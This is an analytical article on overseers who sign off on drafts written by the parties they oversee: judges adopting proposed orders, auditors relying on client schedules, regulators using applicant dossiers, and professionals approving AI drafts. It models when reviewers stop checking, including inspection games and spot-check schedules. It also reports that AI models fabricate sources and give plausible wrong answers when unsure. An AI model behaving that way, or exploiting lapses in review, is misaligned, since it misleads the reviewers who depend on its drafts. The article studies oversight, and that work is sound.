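# Overseers who sign off on drafts prepared by the party they oversee

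## How overseers come to approve documents written by those they oversee

In law, accounting and regulation, officials and professionals often sign documents that they did not write. Many of these documents come from the party whose claims they have to judge, such as the lawyer for one side, a company under audit or a manufacturer that wants a licence. People in many occupations now also approve text that artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft for them. The drafter is the party that writes such a document, and the reviewer is the person or body with authority to approve, change or reject it. The arrangement saves reviewers a great deal of work, but it carries a risk of rubber-stamping, which means approving a draft without a check that could have changed the outcome.

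A signature looks the same whether the reviewer tested every line or signed without reading the draft. Readers can judge how much weight an approval deserves only if they know how the draft reached the reviewer and what the reviewer did with it.

### Courts

In an American trial court, the judge usually announces a ruling aloud, and somebody later puts it in writing for the judge to sign. If the two versions differ, the written order generally controls. In many courts, a lawyer for the winning side drafts this order. The draft, called a proposed order, often contains proposed findings of fact, which are statements of what happened that support the legal conclusions.

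Judge Stroud of the North Carolina Court of Appeals writes in *What the Court of Appeals Wants You to Know About Drafting Orders* (2025) that trial judges tell her attorneys draft most of their orders, sometimes with no more guidance than "Your motion is allowed; please prepare an order." Judges may also write the order themselves or ask several parties for drafts, as Heinle notes in *Circulating Draft Orders in Juvenile Abuse, Neglect, Dependency Proceedings*. According to Ulate (2019), in *The Ghost in the Courtroom*, some judges ask one side for a draft before announcing a decision, and some adopt a party's legal reasoning as well as its facts.

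Under the California Rules of Court's *Rule 5.125. Preparation, service, and submission of order after hearing* (2026), a judge in a family case who does not write the order can assign it to one party, who has 10 days from the hearing to send the other side a draft. The other side has until day 20 to approve it, or to object and write an alternative. If it objects, the two sides must confer, and if they still disagree, each sends the judge its own version with a letter explaining the differences. If the other side never answers, the drafter submits the draft without approval by day 25, and the judge must compare it with the court's own record before signing. For motions in general, *Rule 3.1312. Preparation and submission of proposed order* gives the winner five days to serve a draft and the opponent five more to respond. In both procedures, the opponent checks only whether the draft matches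 the ruling.

When the judge signs the draft, it becomes the court's decision, and the judge is responsible for it no matter who wrote it. The parties must obey it. Judges who handle the case later work from it, and appeal judges read it to learn the trial judge's reasons and usually defer to its findings of fact.

### Audits

A company's management writes the financial statements, and the auditor signs a separate report on them instead of adopting the statements as the auditor's own. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of public companies. Under its standard *AS 3101*, the auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, states that the financial statements are management's responsibility, and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". The opinion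 offers reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee, because auditors test only a sample of the evidence.

Clients draft some of the material in their auditors' working papers. A client-prepared schedule is a table, calculation or analysis that a company makes for its auditor. Audit New Zealand, a public-sector auditor, asks clients to assemble a whole file of supporting documents. Its *How to use this tool* tells clients that the auditor will use the file as audit evidence and that good preparation makes the audit more efficient. The checklist in its *Audit file requirements* calls for a lead schedule for every balance, with this year's figure, last year's figure, the change in dollars and per cent, and an explanation of the change, so the auditor sees the client's explanation alongside the figures.

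PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors to test whether company-produced information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it. It ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. PCAOB staff warn in *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) that an auditor who checks equipment purchases by picking items from the company's own list may miss errors or fictitious entries if nobody has tested whether the list is complete.

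### Regulators

A manufacturer that wants approval for a pesticide or a drug submits a dossier containing the safety studies, the data and its own summaries of them. *Frequently asked questions on the procedure for the re-assessment of glyphosate* (2015), from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), describes how the European Union re-assessed the weedkiller glyphosate. A coalition of manufacturers, the Glyphosate Task Force, submitted the dossier. German agencies, with BfR responsible for human health, wrote an assessment report from the dossier and their own literature search. Experts from other member states and the public commented on the report, the German agencies revised it, and the European Food Safety Authority wrote a conclusion based on the revised version. The European Commission then had to decide, in consultation with the member states.

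Approval at the end of this chain means the substance may be used in pesticides in the EU. National authorities rely on it when they license individual products, and farmers and consumers rely on it less directly. The Commission acts on a conclusion based on a report, which is based partly on the applicants' dossier, so a great deal depends on the first official reading of that dossier. BfR states that its staff evaluated the original studies themselves. It says it included the applicants' summaries of the toxicological studies in its report, after correcting errors, and put its own assessment in highlighted paragraphs. BfR adds that authorities across the EU followed the same dossier-based procedure for more than 450 other approved substances.

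The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) openly shares drafting with applicants seeking approval of cancer drugs, through a voluntary template called the *Assessment Aid*. The applicant writes its position, and FDA reviewers later add to the same document whether they agree and what else they found. The template keeps their text separate, so readers can see who wrote what, which they can't do with a signed proposed order.

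### AI drafts

The newest setting has the fewest formal steps. A professional asks a language model to draft a legal brief, a reply to a patient or a piece of software, may edit the draft, and then signs or sends it. The professional makes the same promise as if they had written it themselves. For instance, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its factual and legal claims. Judges, patients and users then rely on the professional's name, often without knowing that a machine wrote the draft.

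The comparison between AI and human drafters is imperfect. A lawyer who writes a proposed order wants one side to win, but the other side knows this and may get a chance to object. An AI system has no client in the case, but it can cite a nonexistent court decision as fluently as a real one, and usually no opponent reads the draft before the professional approves it.

Jordan Rothman, a practising lawyer, argues in Above the Law's *More Courts Should Ask Litigants to Provide Proposed Orders* (2025) that party drafts could reduce judges' mistakes, including fabricated authorities in opinions that judges wrote with AI. But the lawyer who prepares the proposed order may also use AI, in which case the judge is the second person to approve a machine's draft.

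### The case for letting the overseen party draft

The drafter usually knows the facts best. A company keeps its own ledgers, and no outsider could reconstruct them at reasonable cost. Lawyers who have prepared a case for months can find the exhibit behind each figure, and Stroud advises judges in long trials to have the lawyers "do the math" and show their sources. One judge she describes collects proposed findings from both sides for each day of a trial and chooses the version he believes while the evidence is fresh. Pesticide law deliberately puts the work on the applicant. BfR explains that the producer is responsible for the product's safety and must prove it, and so must carry out and pay for the studies.

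Reviewers also lack time and staff. In 2008 the median American state court received more than 1,500 non-traffic cases per judge, Ulate reports, and the country has about 30,000 state judges and 1,700 federal ones but only a little over 15,000 law clerks. Most of North Carolina's trial courts have no staff to help with orders. At the FDA, the head of the cancer-drug programme wanted reviewers to spend less time cutting and pasting from applications, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Assessment Aid May Spell the End of Dueling Advisory Committee Briefing*.

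Workload cannot be the whole explanation, though, and local custom seems to matter as well. Ulate points out that California judges had more incoming cases on average in 2008 (2,157) than judges in Texas (1,982) or Alabama (1,570), yet Texas and Alabama are where observers have documented prosecutors regularly writing judges' opinions.

An overseer may also approve a draft because it is right. Most motions are routine and have a predictable outcome, according to Above the Law, and a lawyer's draft supplies the standard language, exact relief and deadlines that a hurried judge might leave out. Stroud has seen appeal courts send cases back because of defects in the written order, even when the trial judge had reached a proper result. Careful drafting by someone with time for it can prevent this.

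Critics answer that lawyers cannot stop being advocates when asked to write a neutral text. They can state only true facts and still choose which to stress and which to omit. Ulate adds that judges who do not write the reasons are no longer forced to work them out, and that the losing party gets its explanation from its opponent. Rothman partly agrees. He expects parties to write in their own favour and judges to edit, and he thinks proposed orders are less useful for motions that could decide the whole case. That limit seems sensible, because the argument from efficiency is strongest where the answer is obvious, and drafts in those cases are the least likely to contain an error that the judge overlooks.

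### Copying, failing to check and reaching a wrong result

Complaints about these approvals tend not to distinguish between a reviewer copying the drafter's words, failing to check them, and making a wrong decision. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

Verbatim adoption means issuing a party's draft as the official decision, word for word or nearly so. An overseer may do this after actually reading the draft. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), excerpted in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions*, the trial judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, spelling mistakes included. But the winning side listed some 94 places where the judge had changed the text, mostly by cutting words or sentences. The appeal court concluded that the judge had certainly read the brief, and objected instead to the quality of the findings. A New York appeal court went further in *Gerenstein v. Williams*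 (2001), reasoning that a judge who adopts a party's findings has more likely weighed the evidence and agreed.

In audits, a reviewer can fail to check without copying anything. PCAOB inspectors use comment forms to notify audit firms of deficiencies. In each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17% of those forms concerned auditors who had done too little to test company data or similar reports. That is a share of the forms, not of audits, and the accounts in question may still have been accurate.

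Checking a draft does not guarantee a correct result, because the draft can influence the person who checks it. Anchoring occurs when a figure or conclusion that reviewers have already seen shifts a judgment they meant to make independently. An auditor who would have estimated a company's bad debts at $5 million might estimate $4 million after seeing the client's figure of $3 million, and feel that the two roughly agree. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. For example, a doctor might approve an AI-drafted reply that recommends penicillin even though the record open in front of them lists the patient's allergy. Anchoring can come from a human's or a machine's draft and can affect even a reviewer who works hard, whereas a reviewer with automation bias may never look at the contrary evidence.

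### Adoption rate and miss rate

The easiest measure to calculate is the adoption rate, the share of drafts, or of statements in them, that the reviewer accepts unchanged. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, adopted prosecutors' findings in 96% of contested death-penalty reviews. A high rate alone is not enough to show that a reviewer did anything wrong, however bad it looks, because a reviewer who receives mostly correct drafts should approve most of them.

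If 5 of every 100 drafts are wrong, a more informative measure is the miss rate, the share of errors that the reviewer fails to correct.

| Reviewer | Drafts approved unchanged | Wrong drafts approved | Adoption rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 95 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Catches three of the five errors | 97 | 2 | 97% | 40% |
| Never reads | 100 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Rewords five correct drafts, checks nothing | 95 | 5 | 95% | 100% |

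The adoption rates of the perfect reviewer and the reviewer who never reads differ by only five percentage points. The fourth reviewer misses every error but has the same adoption rate as the perfect reviewer, because they polish the prose of five sound drafts.

If a share *e* of drafts is wrong, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those and leaves every correct draft alone, the adoption rate is 1 − *e*(1 − *m*). An observer cannot work out *e* or *m* from the adoption rate alone. A rate of 97% could come from a reviewer who catches every error when 3% of drafts are wrong, or from one who misses 85% of errors when 20% of drafts are wrong. The rate also depends on whether it counts statements or whole drafts. If a judge corrects one finding in a draft of 200, the adoption rate is 99.5% by statements and zero by whole drafts.

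The miss rate alone is not a fair test, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would miss nothing and be useless. A fair test also counts the correct drafts that the reviewer spoils or refuses. Calculating a miss rate also requires knowing which drafts were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows that.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Text comparisons between the draft and the signed document measure copying and the adoption rate. Dates can sometimes also indicate whether the signer checked the draft, since a judge who signs hundreds of pages within hours of receiving them has probably not checked them against the evidence. Case reports establish that a particular error passed from a draft into a signed document, but not how often this happens, because cases come to light mainly when someone appeals or investigates. Inspections of working papers, such as the PCAOB's, measure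 whether reviewers did the required tests and recorded them.

Experiments can measure the miss rate directly. Researchers put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. They can also measure anchoring by showing different figures to different groups. But participants may read more carefully than they would on a busy workday, or less carefully because nothing is at stake. Records of daily practice, such as software logs of AI drafts, cover large volumes of real work and include edits and time spent, but they don't show which errors reviewers missed. A back-check can provide some of this information. Someone independent repeats a portion of the review, ideally without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, and the differences give an estimate of what the first reviewer missed. This estimate is likely to be too low because it excludes errors that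 both people overlook.

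## Theory: when a reviewer checks a draft and when it signs unread

Reading a draft properly takes time, and most drafts are sound. Economists therefore treat checking as a choice in which a sensible person weighs the effort against the likely benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, applies this reasoning to a programmer who must approve code that an AI wrote. Reading every change, working out what the code should do and running the tests take far more effort than clicking "approve". If the harm from a missed defect seems remote, a shallow review is rational "even for someone who intends to be careful". The guide also describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were easier to see.

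Formal models of this reasoning predict that better drafts can lead to more bad approvals, and that heavier penalties can leave cheating as common as before.

### Better drafts, less checking

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss (here, the reviewer) has formal authority and a subordinate (the drafter) proposes projects. At the start, neither knows which of several projects is any good.

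- *B* is the reviewer's benefit from the option that suits them best.
- *e* is now the chance that the drafter finds out what the options are worth.
- α measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, it is the chance that the drafter's favourite option is also the reviewer's favourite. If it isn't, the reviewer gains nothing from it.
- *E* is the reviewer's effort, measured as the chance that they find out for themselves what the options are worth.
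- *g*(*E*) is the cost of that effort, which climbs more steeply as *E* grows.

With probability *E*, the reviewer knows the answer, overrules the draft if necessary and gets *B*. Otherwise the reviewer depends on the drafter, who has something to propose with probability *e*, and the proposal is worth α*B* on average. The reviewer's expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

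An uninformed reviewer signs the draft because some of the other options are disastrous and choosing one blindly would be worse. But if the drafter has evidence that the reviewer can verify at a glance, the reviewer can refuse to sign until the drafter has ruled out the harmful options.

A little more effort raises the payoff by *B* − *e*α*B* and costs *g*′(*E*), the slope of the cost curve. The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

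(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

Suppose *B* is 1 and effort costs *E*²/2, so the slope of the cost is *E*. Then *E* = 1 − α*e*, and the miss rate is 1 − *E*, because the reviewer misses a bad draft whenever they have not found the answer themselves.

| Drafter | α | *e* | Reviewer's effort *E* | Miss rate | Bad drafts signed per 100 decisions | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.52 |
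| Excellent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 81% | 7.3 | 0.83 |

The excellent drafter's proposals are bad far less often, yet the reviewer signs nearly twice as many bad ones. The reviewer is still better off, because good proposals arrive more often and checking takes less work. A litigant who loses because of a bad order doesn't share in those gains.

These figures assume that the reviewer investigates while the drafter is still working. Many reviewers start only when the draft arrives. Then *e* drops out of the condition, which becomes (1 − α)*B* = *g*′(*E*). With the same costs, *E* is 0.5 when α is 0.5 and 0.1 when α is 0.9. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the document usually have to approve it. A trial judge who heard the witnesses before the proposed order arrived is in a better position than a regulator who first sees the studies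 in the applicant's dossier.

Workload reduces checking further. If one reviewer oversees *m* similar drafters and the burden of reviewing depends on total effort, the reviewer's effort on each falls to (1 − α*e*)/*m*. With ten mediocre drafters, it drops from 0.8 to 0.08. AI tools can increase *m* very quickly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a news report that Stripe's Minions system proposes more than 1,300 changes to the company's live software every week. The guide notes that the supply of human judgment does not grow to match.

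Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer needs about a day on average to find the answer, and α is 0.9. If we ignore interest, the model implies that the reviewer should sign at once whenever the decision will lose its value within nine days, because waiting would lose more value than the occasional correction would add.

The drafter in this model also chooses how much effort to make. If *b* is the drafter's private benefit from getting their own way, they work until (1 − *E*)*b* equals the cost of a little more effort. A reviewer who checks more overrules the drafter more often, so the drafter has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole conclude that some overload can be useful, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere.

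That conclusion may not hold for an AI drafter. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. The model's account of the reviewer still applies well, but nothing suggests that a language model researches a brief less thoroughly because a strict lawyer will read it. If *e* does not depend on *E*, an overloaded reviewer loses control without getting any extra initiative from the drafter.

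The model also assumes that a drafter who has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing, so the arrival of a draft is evidence that the drafter has learned something. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common training method, rewarding AI models for answers that people prefer, pushes them towards plausible but incorrect answers when they are unsure. Suppose an uninformed AI writes a draft anyway, and the reviewer loses *D* by approving it. The condition becomes (1 − α*e*)*B* + (1 − *e*)*D* = *g*′(*E*). If *D* is 5, the right level of reviewer's effort for the excellent drafter in the table rises from 0.19 to 0.69. A reviewer who treats a fluent AI draft like one from a trusted colleague would therefore check far too little.

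### When the drafter may slant the draft

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows beforehand which option is wrong. They contrast this with embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know what counts as wrong and closer monitoring improves behaviour. Economists study the second kind of case with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to look. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir trace the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and survey later uses, including auditing and accounting.

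Suppose a drafter can write a draft honestly or slant it in their own favour. Checking takes the reviewer effort *c* and exposes a slanted draft with probability *d*. If a slanted draft gets through, the reviewer loses *L* and the drafter gains *G*. A drafter who gets caught loses *F*.

| | Honest draft | Slanted draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer signs unread | Reviewer 0; drafter 0 | Reviewer −*L*; drafter *G* |
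| Reviewer checks | Reviewer −*c*; drafter 0 | Reviewer −*c* − (1 − *d*)*L*; drafter (1 − *d*)*G* − *dF* |

If the reviewer never checked, the drafter would always slant the draft. The reviewer would then always check, the drafter would stop slanting, and the reviewer would stop checking again. This assumes that checking is worth the effort against a drafter who always slants, and that the drafter gains nothing by slanting against a reviewer who always checks. The only stable outcome is for the reviewer to check some drafts and the drafter to slant some, both unpredictably, at rates that leave neither able to gain by changing.

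Let *s* be the share of drafts that the drafter slants. Signing unread costs the reviewer *sL* on average, and checking costs *c* + *s*(1 − *d*)*L*. The two are equal when *c* = *sdL*, so

*s* = *c*/(*dL*).

Let *k* be the share of drafts that the reviewer checks. The reviewer catches a slanted draft with probability *kd*, so slanting earns the drafter (1 − *kd*)*G* − *kdF* on average, while honesty earns nothing. These are equal when

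*k* = *G*/(*d*(*G* + *F*)).

If *c* = 2, *d* = 0.6, *L* = 100, *G* = 10 and *F* = 40, the drafter slants 2/60 of drafts (about 3%) and the reviewer checks 10/30 of all drafts (about 33%). The reviewer's miss rate is 1 − *kd*, which is 80%.

| | Drafts slanted | Drafts checked | Miss rate | Slanted drafts signed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3.3% | 33% | 80% | 27 |
| Penalty rises from 40 to 90 | 3.3% | 17% | 90% | 30 |
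| Cost of checking falls from 2 to 1 | 1.7% | 33% | 80% | 13 |
| Detection rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 2.2% | 22% | 80% | 18 |

A heavier penalty discourages slanting only at first. The reviewer then finds that checks rarely turn anything up and does fewer of them, until slanting benefits the drafter again. Slanting settles at the rate that makes a check just worth the reviewer's effort, and that rate doesn't depend on the drafter's penalty. Making checks easier lowers the rate, because the reviewer is then willing to check even when slanting is rarer.

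*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this independence from the penalty a paradox that undermines the case for deterrence and argues that it disappears in a model where strategies evolve in a finite population. The standard result also depends on the reviewer being free to check less when cheating becomes rare.

A reviewer who commits to a schedule gives up that freedom. In *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), when an inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. In the example above, a reviewer bound to check slightly more than a third of all drafts would spend about 0.67 per draft and face no slanting, compared with an average loss of 3.33 per draft without the commitment. A heavier penalty helps a reviewer who has committed, because with a penalty of 90 the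 reviewer would need to check only one draft in six.

A reviewer who promises to check drafts at random will find the promise hard to keep, because once drafters are honest, every check looks like a waste. Somebody else may therefore have to enforce the schedule, as when the organisers of an audit trial in Gujarat, India, arranged random back-checks. The reviewer may also be tempted to keep reducing the number of checks and raising the stakes of each one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves that a principal who commits to random inspection can keep saving money by inspecting less and paying proportionally more for the outcomes they do inspect, so the problem has no equilibrium.

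### An AI drafter that does not fear being caught

The inspection game assumes that the drafter wants something and changes course when the risk of getting caught rises. Agarwal and colleagues show when this can be true of AI. They used rewards and penalties to train one copy of a small language model to write programs and another to expose bugs in them. In their equations, as in the inspection game, a bigger penalty for the writer reduces auditing but does not change the error rate. With one fixed set of rewards, the writer improved until correct programs became common and the auditor had too little incentive to keep checking. Midway through training, the auditor raised no objection 99.7% of the time, and most remaining errors went undetected. When the researchers varied the rewards during training, the pair produced up to 52% fewer faulty programs than the best fixed alternative.

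Those models responded to penalties because each penalty altered them. But when a doctor rejects a bad draft from a finished model, the rejection does not alter the model, which will write the next draft in the same way unless its developer later uses the rejection in training.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. In its simulations, language-model agents submitted explanations to a reviewing agent that made light random spot-checks, and bad approvals stayed rare. The paper credits both deterrence and the reviewing agent's cautious approval rules. But bad approvals stayed rare even when the gain from cheating exceeded the expected penalty, where deterrence alone would predict more cheating. The approval rules therefore probably explain much of the result.

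If an AI makes errors at a fixed rate *p* whatever the reviewer does, the game becomes a simple decision for the reviewer. A check is worthwhile when *pdL* is greater than *c*, which in the example means when *p* is above 3.3%. A rational reviewer therefore checks every draft if *p* is above that rate and none if it is below. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the error rate from 5% to 3%. The reviewer, who used to check every draft and catch 60% of the errors, now checks none, so the number of wrong drafts signed rises from two in every hundred to three.

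*L* counts only the reviewer's own loss, so when a patient or a customer bears most of the harm, a self-interested reviewer will stop checking too early. The threshold also depends on the reviewer's skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating junior work removes the training that produces expert checkers. If the next generation of reviewers detects only 30% of errors instead of 60%, checking will not be worthwhile when the error rate is below 6.7%.

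### A reviewer who stops checking stops learning

All these calculations assume that the reviewer knows how good the drafter is. Reviewers learn that mainly by checking. Someone who signs 1,000 drafts unread will find no errors whether the true error rate is 2% or 8%, and may take this as proof that the drafts are good.

Suppose that the error rate was 2% when the reviewer stopped checking and that a software update then raised it to 8%. With the earlier costs, each unread draft now costs 2.8 more than a checked one, but the reviewer has no way of noticing. If they had kept checking a random 100 of every 1,000 drafts, they would expect to find about five errors in those 100 at the higher rate and about one at the lower. At the higher rate, the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. These checks would cost a net 80 per 1,000 drafts while the drafts remained good, whereas leaving all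 drafts unread after the update costs 2,800 more per 1,000 than checking them all.

When the drafter is human, an opponent's objection or an appeal may still expose mistakes. Working with the same drafter repeatedly also helps. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner who takes advice from the same biased adviser over several decisions learns how accurate the advice is, which weakens the adviser's incentive to distort it. A deployed AI model has no such incentive for repetition to weaken, and its accuracy on past drafts may not predict its accuracy once the model or the kind of work changes.

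An employer could try to keep reviewers alert by paying for accurate results. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the payments needed grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose the AI errs in a share *p* of documents, and a reviewer who puts in effort *x* catches that share of the errors. The effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of *x*²/2 in money, and each correct final document earns them a reward *R*. Extra effort affects the reward only when the AI has made a mistake, so the reviewer chooses *x* = *pR*. To keep them catching half the errors, the employer must offer 5 per document when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues show that the same problem affects more elaborate payment rules based on accuracy alone, including bonuses tied to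 random spot-checks.

The proposed solution is to seed some drafts with errors. If the employer puts a known mistake into 5% of drafts and pays a bonus of 10 for each one the reviewer corrects, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5, however good the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per draft. The reviewer must not be able to tell the seeded errors from the AI's real ones, or they will look only for the seeded ones. Seeded errors do not show how often the AI makes mistakes, so somebody still has to check a sample of its ordinary drafts.

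### Sceptical readers and rival drafts

A reviewer can also learn from what a draft leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when a decision-maker can trust parties who have an interest in the result and supply verifiable information, which they can hide but not falsify.

Imagine a manufacturer holds a safety study with a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the regulator to believe the score is high. If the regulator took silence to mean an average score of 3, a manufacturer with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2, so a manufacturer with a 3 would publish too. By the same reasoning, so would a manufacturer with a 2, and the regulator can infer that silence means a 1. A sufficiently sceptical regulator can therefore learn the score without a rival party. But Milgrom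 and Roberts's argument requires the regulator to understand the subject and know what the manufacturer wants.

The reasoning also fails if the manufacturer may have no study at all. Suppose it has one only half the time. A manufacturer with a score of 1 or 2 can then stay silent and pass for one with no study. The regulator averages over all the silent manufacturers and estimates a score of about 2.6, which is higher than the actual score of any manufacturer hiding a study.

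A rival can solve this problem. Suppose a consumer group holds the same study, whenever one exists, and wants the regulator to believe the score is low. The manufacturer will publish a 4 or a 5, and the consumer group will publish a 1 or a 2. Even a naive regulator who takes silence to mean a 3 now reaches the right score whenever there is a study. This works because the two have the same evidence and opposite interests, and can prove what they say. A second manufacturer of the same product would add nothing, since it would hide the same scores. Milgrom and Roberts warn that competition generally does not help an unsophisticated or ill-informed reader unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

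Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study parties who choose what evidence to produce and whose interests conflict completely. They find that most such conflicts lead to full disclosure. The exceptions arise when a party's payoff rises in a straight line with the reader's belief over some range of possibilities, so that more information there doesn't change the party's average payoff. When a judge must rule for one side or the other, full disclosure is usually the only stable outcome.

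The results are less encouraging when the parties hold different evidence and pay to present it. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), a party with moderately good evidence weighs the cost of presenting it against the bad impression that silence would leave. If another party is also supplying evidence, the first can expect that evidence to move the reader towards the truth and repair some of the bad impression for free. The first party therefore discloses less, even if the other is an opponent, and adding a party can leave the reader worse off. When hiding evidence costs money instead, for example because of fines, each party's disclosure encourages the other's. US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. Penalties like this should make rival submissions more informative.

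Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider who will look for the evidence. Suppose that a judge can rule for either side or leave matters as they stand, and that investigators earn a reward only if their work leads to a ruling. Searching for evidence on one side costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator who searches on both sides raises the chance of a ruling only from 40% to 48%, because strong evidence for each side cancels out. The second search is therefore worth its cost only if the reward is at least 12.5. An advocate, by contrast, earns a reward only when their own side wins. If the opponent is also searching, an advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning, so a reward of about 4.2 is enough. At these minimum rewards, the neutral investigator receives 6 on average, while the two advocates together receive 2, which just covers the cost of their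 searches. A neutral investigator who could hide evidence would suppress one side's whenever they found evidence for both.

Together these models are a good argument for rules like the one in Texas, under which both sides file drafts. Each side has a reason to find and present what the other omits. Comparing the drafts also shows the judge which points are in dispute, so checking takes less work, and in the inspection game that reduces slanting. The argument is weaker if one side has no lawyer or cannot afford to look for evidence, and neither draft will correct a mistake that both sides share.

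It weakens further when AI systems write the drafts. The threat of punishment discourages people from forging evidence but doesn't stop a language model from inventing a source, so the reader must first confirm that the evidence exists. Scepticism about omissions is also harder. If an AI-drafted reply to a patient does not mention an allergy, the doctor can't tell whether the patient has none, the model never received the record or the model overlooked it.

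An office could still tell one AI system to argue for a conclusion and another to argue against it. Neither needs a reward to search, so Dewatripont and Tirole's saving no longer applies. The value of the second draft then depends on whether it contains what the first one missed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because systems with similar designs make correlated errors. If each of two systems overlooks an important fact 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 4% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will overlook it 12% of the time. If they always fail together, both will overlook it 20% of the time, and no difference between the drafts will alert the reviewer to the omission.

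## Text comparisons: how much of the official decision is the party's own draft

Comparing a party's draft with the official document shows how much of the draft ended up in the decision. Researchers have done this for death-penalty rulings in Texas and for Germany's safety assessment of glyphosate, and in both cases found that officials had issued long passages written by an interested party. It is harder to tell whether the officials checked those passages first.

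### How the comparison works

The researcher compares the draft with the official decision, by eye if the findings are numbered, or with software that marks every run of words the two texts share. The copied material can then be counted as a share of the draft or as a share of the decision. If a party proposes 100 findings, and the judge adopts 50 of them and writes another 150, the judge has adopted 50% of the draft, but only 25% of the ruling comes from the party. The Texas and glyphosate percentages are not comparable because the Texas researchers measured how much of the draft the judges accepted, while the glyphosate researchers measured how much of the official text came from the draft.

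The amount of matching text can overstate or understate how much a reviewer relied on the party's draft. Two documents may share a passage because both quote the same statute or scientific abstract. A reviewer who rewords a draft without checking it can bring the match close to zero.

Researchers therefore also check the dates and look for substantive changes, which are good evidence that the reviewer read the draft. Typing errors left in the official version suggest that nobody proofread it, but they are weak evidence alone. The judge in *Andre v. Bendix*, for example, left the spelling mistakes in a brief he had clearly read.

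### Death-penalty rulings in Harris County

Harris County, which includes Houston, has carried out more executions than any American state except Texas. A prisoner sentenced to death there can file a habeas application, which challenges the conviction or sentence, often with evidence that the jury never heard. Prisoners often claim that their defence lawyer failed to investigate. A 1995 Texas statute requires both the prosecution and the prisoner to file proposed findings. The trial judge then makes findings and recommends whether to grant relief. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals makes the final decision but defers heavily to the trial judge on the facts. The federal courts also defer, so the trial judge may be the only judge who examines the evidence.

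Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, compared the judges' findings with the prosecutors' drafts in every Harris County case since 1995 for which they could find the documents. They assembled 199 complete sets from the archives of the appeal court, the state and the county clerk, and analysed the 191 in which the prosecution had opposed relief.

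The prosecutors had proposed 21,275 findings of fact and conclusions of law, and the judges adopted 20,261 of them (95%) word for word. In 183 of the 191 sets (96%), the judge adopted every proposed finding and conclusion. In 167 of those 183, the judge left the heading unchanged, so the official ruling still carries a title such as "State's Proposed Findings of Fact". In the other 16, the judge made only cosmetic changes, such as a new title or a different order. Judges recommended relief in six cases and ruled against the prisoner in 185, and they wrote two of those 185 rulings themselves.

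Harris County judges adopted single findings at almost the same rate as whole drafts, which can happen only if the judges who departed from a draft discarded most of it. Practically all of the 1,014 findings that judges did not adopt come from eight sets, about 127 per set. Judges hardly ever corrected only a few points in a prosecution draft. In one exception, noted in a footnote, the judge struck a phrase from two of 113 findings, and Steiker and colleagues still count that set as verbatim.

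At least 47 judges signed findings, and the records are complete for 40 of them. Of those 40, 34 adopted every prosecution finding in every case. Judges signed about four sets of findings on average, and adopting every finding means little for a judge who signed only one set. But one judge signed 15 sets without changing any findings, and another adopted all 1,109 findings in nine proceedings.

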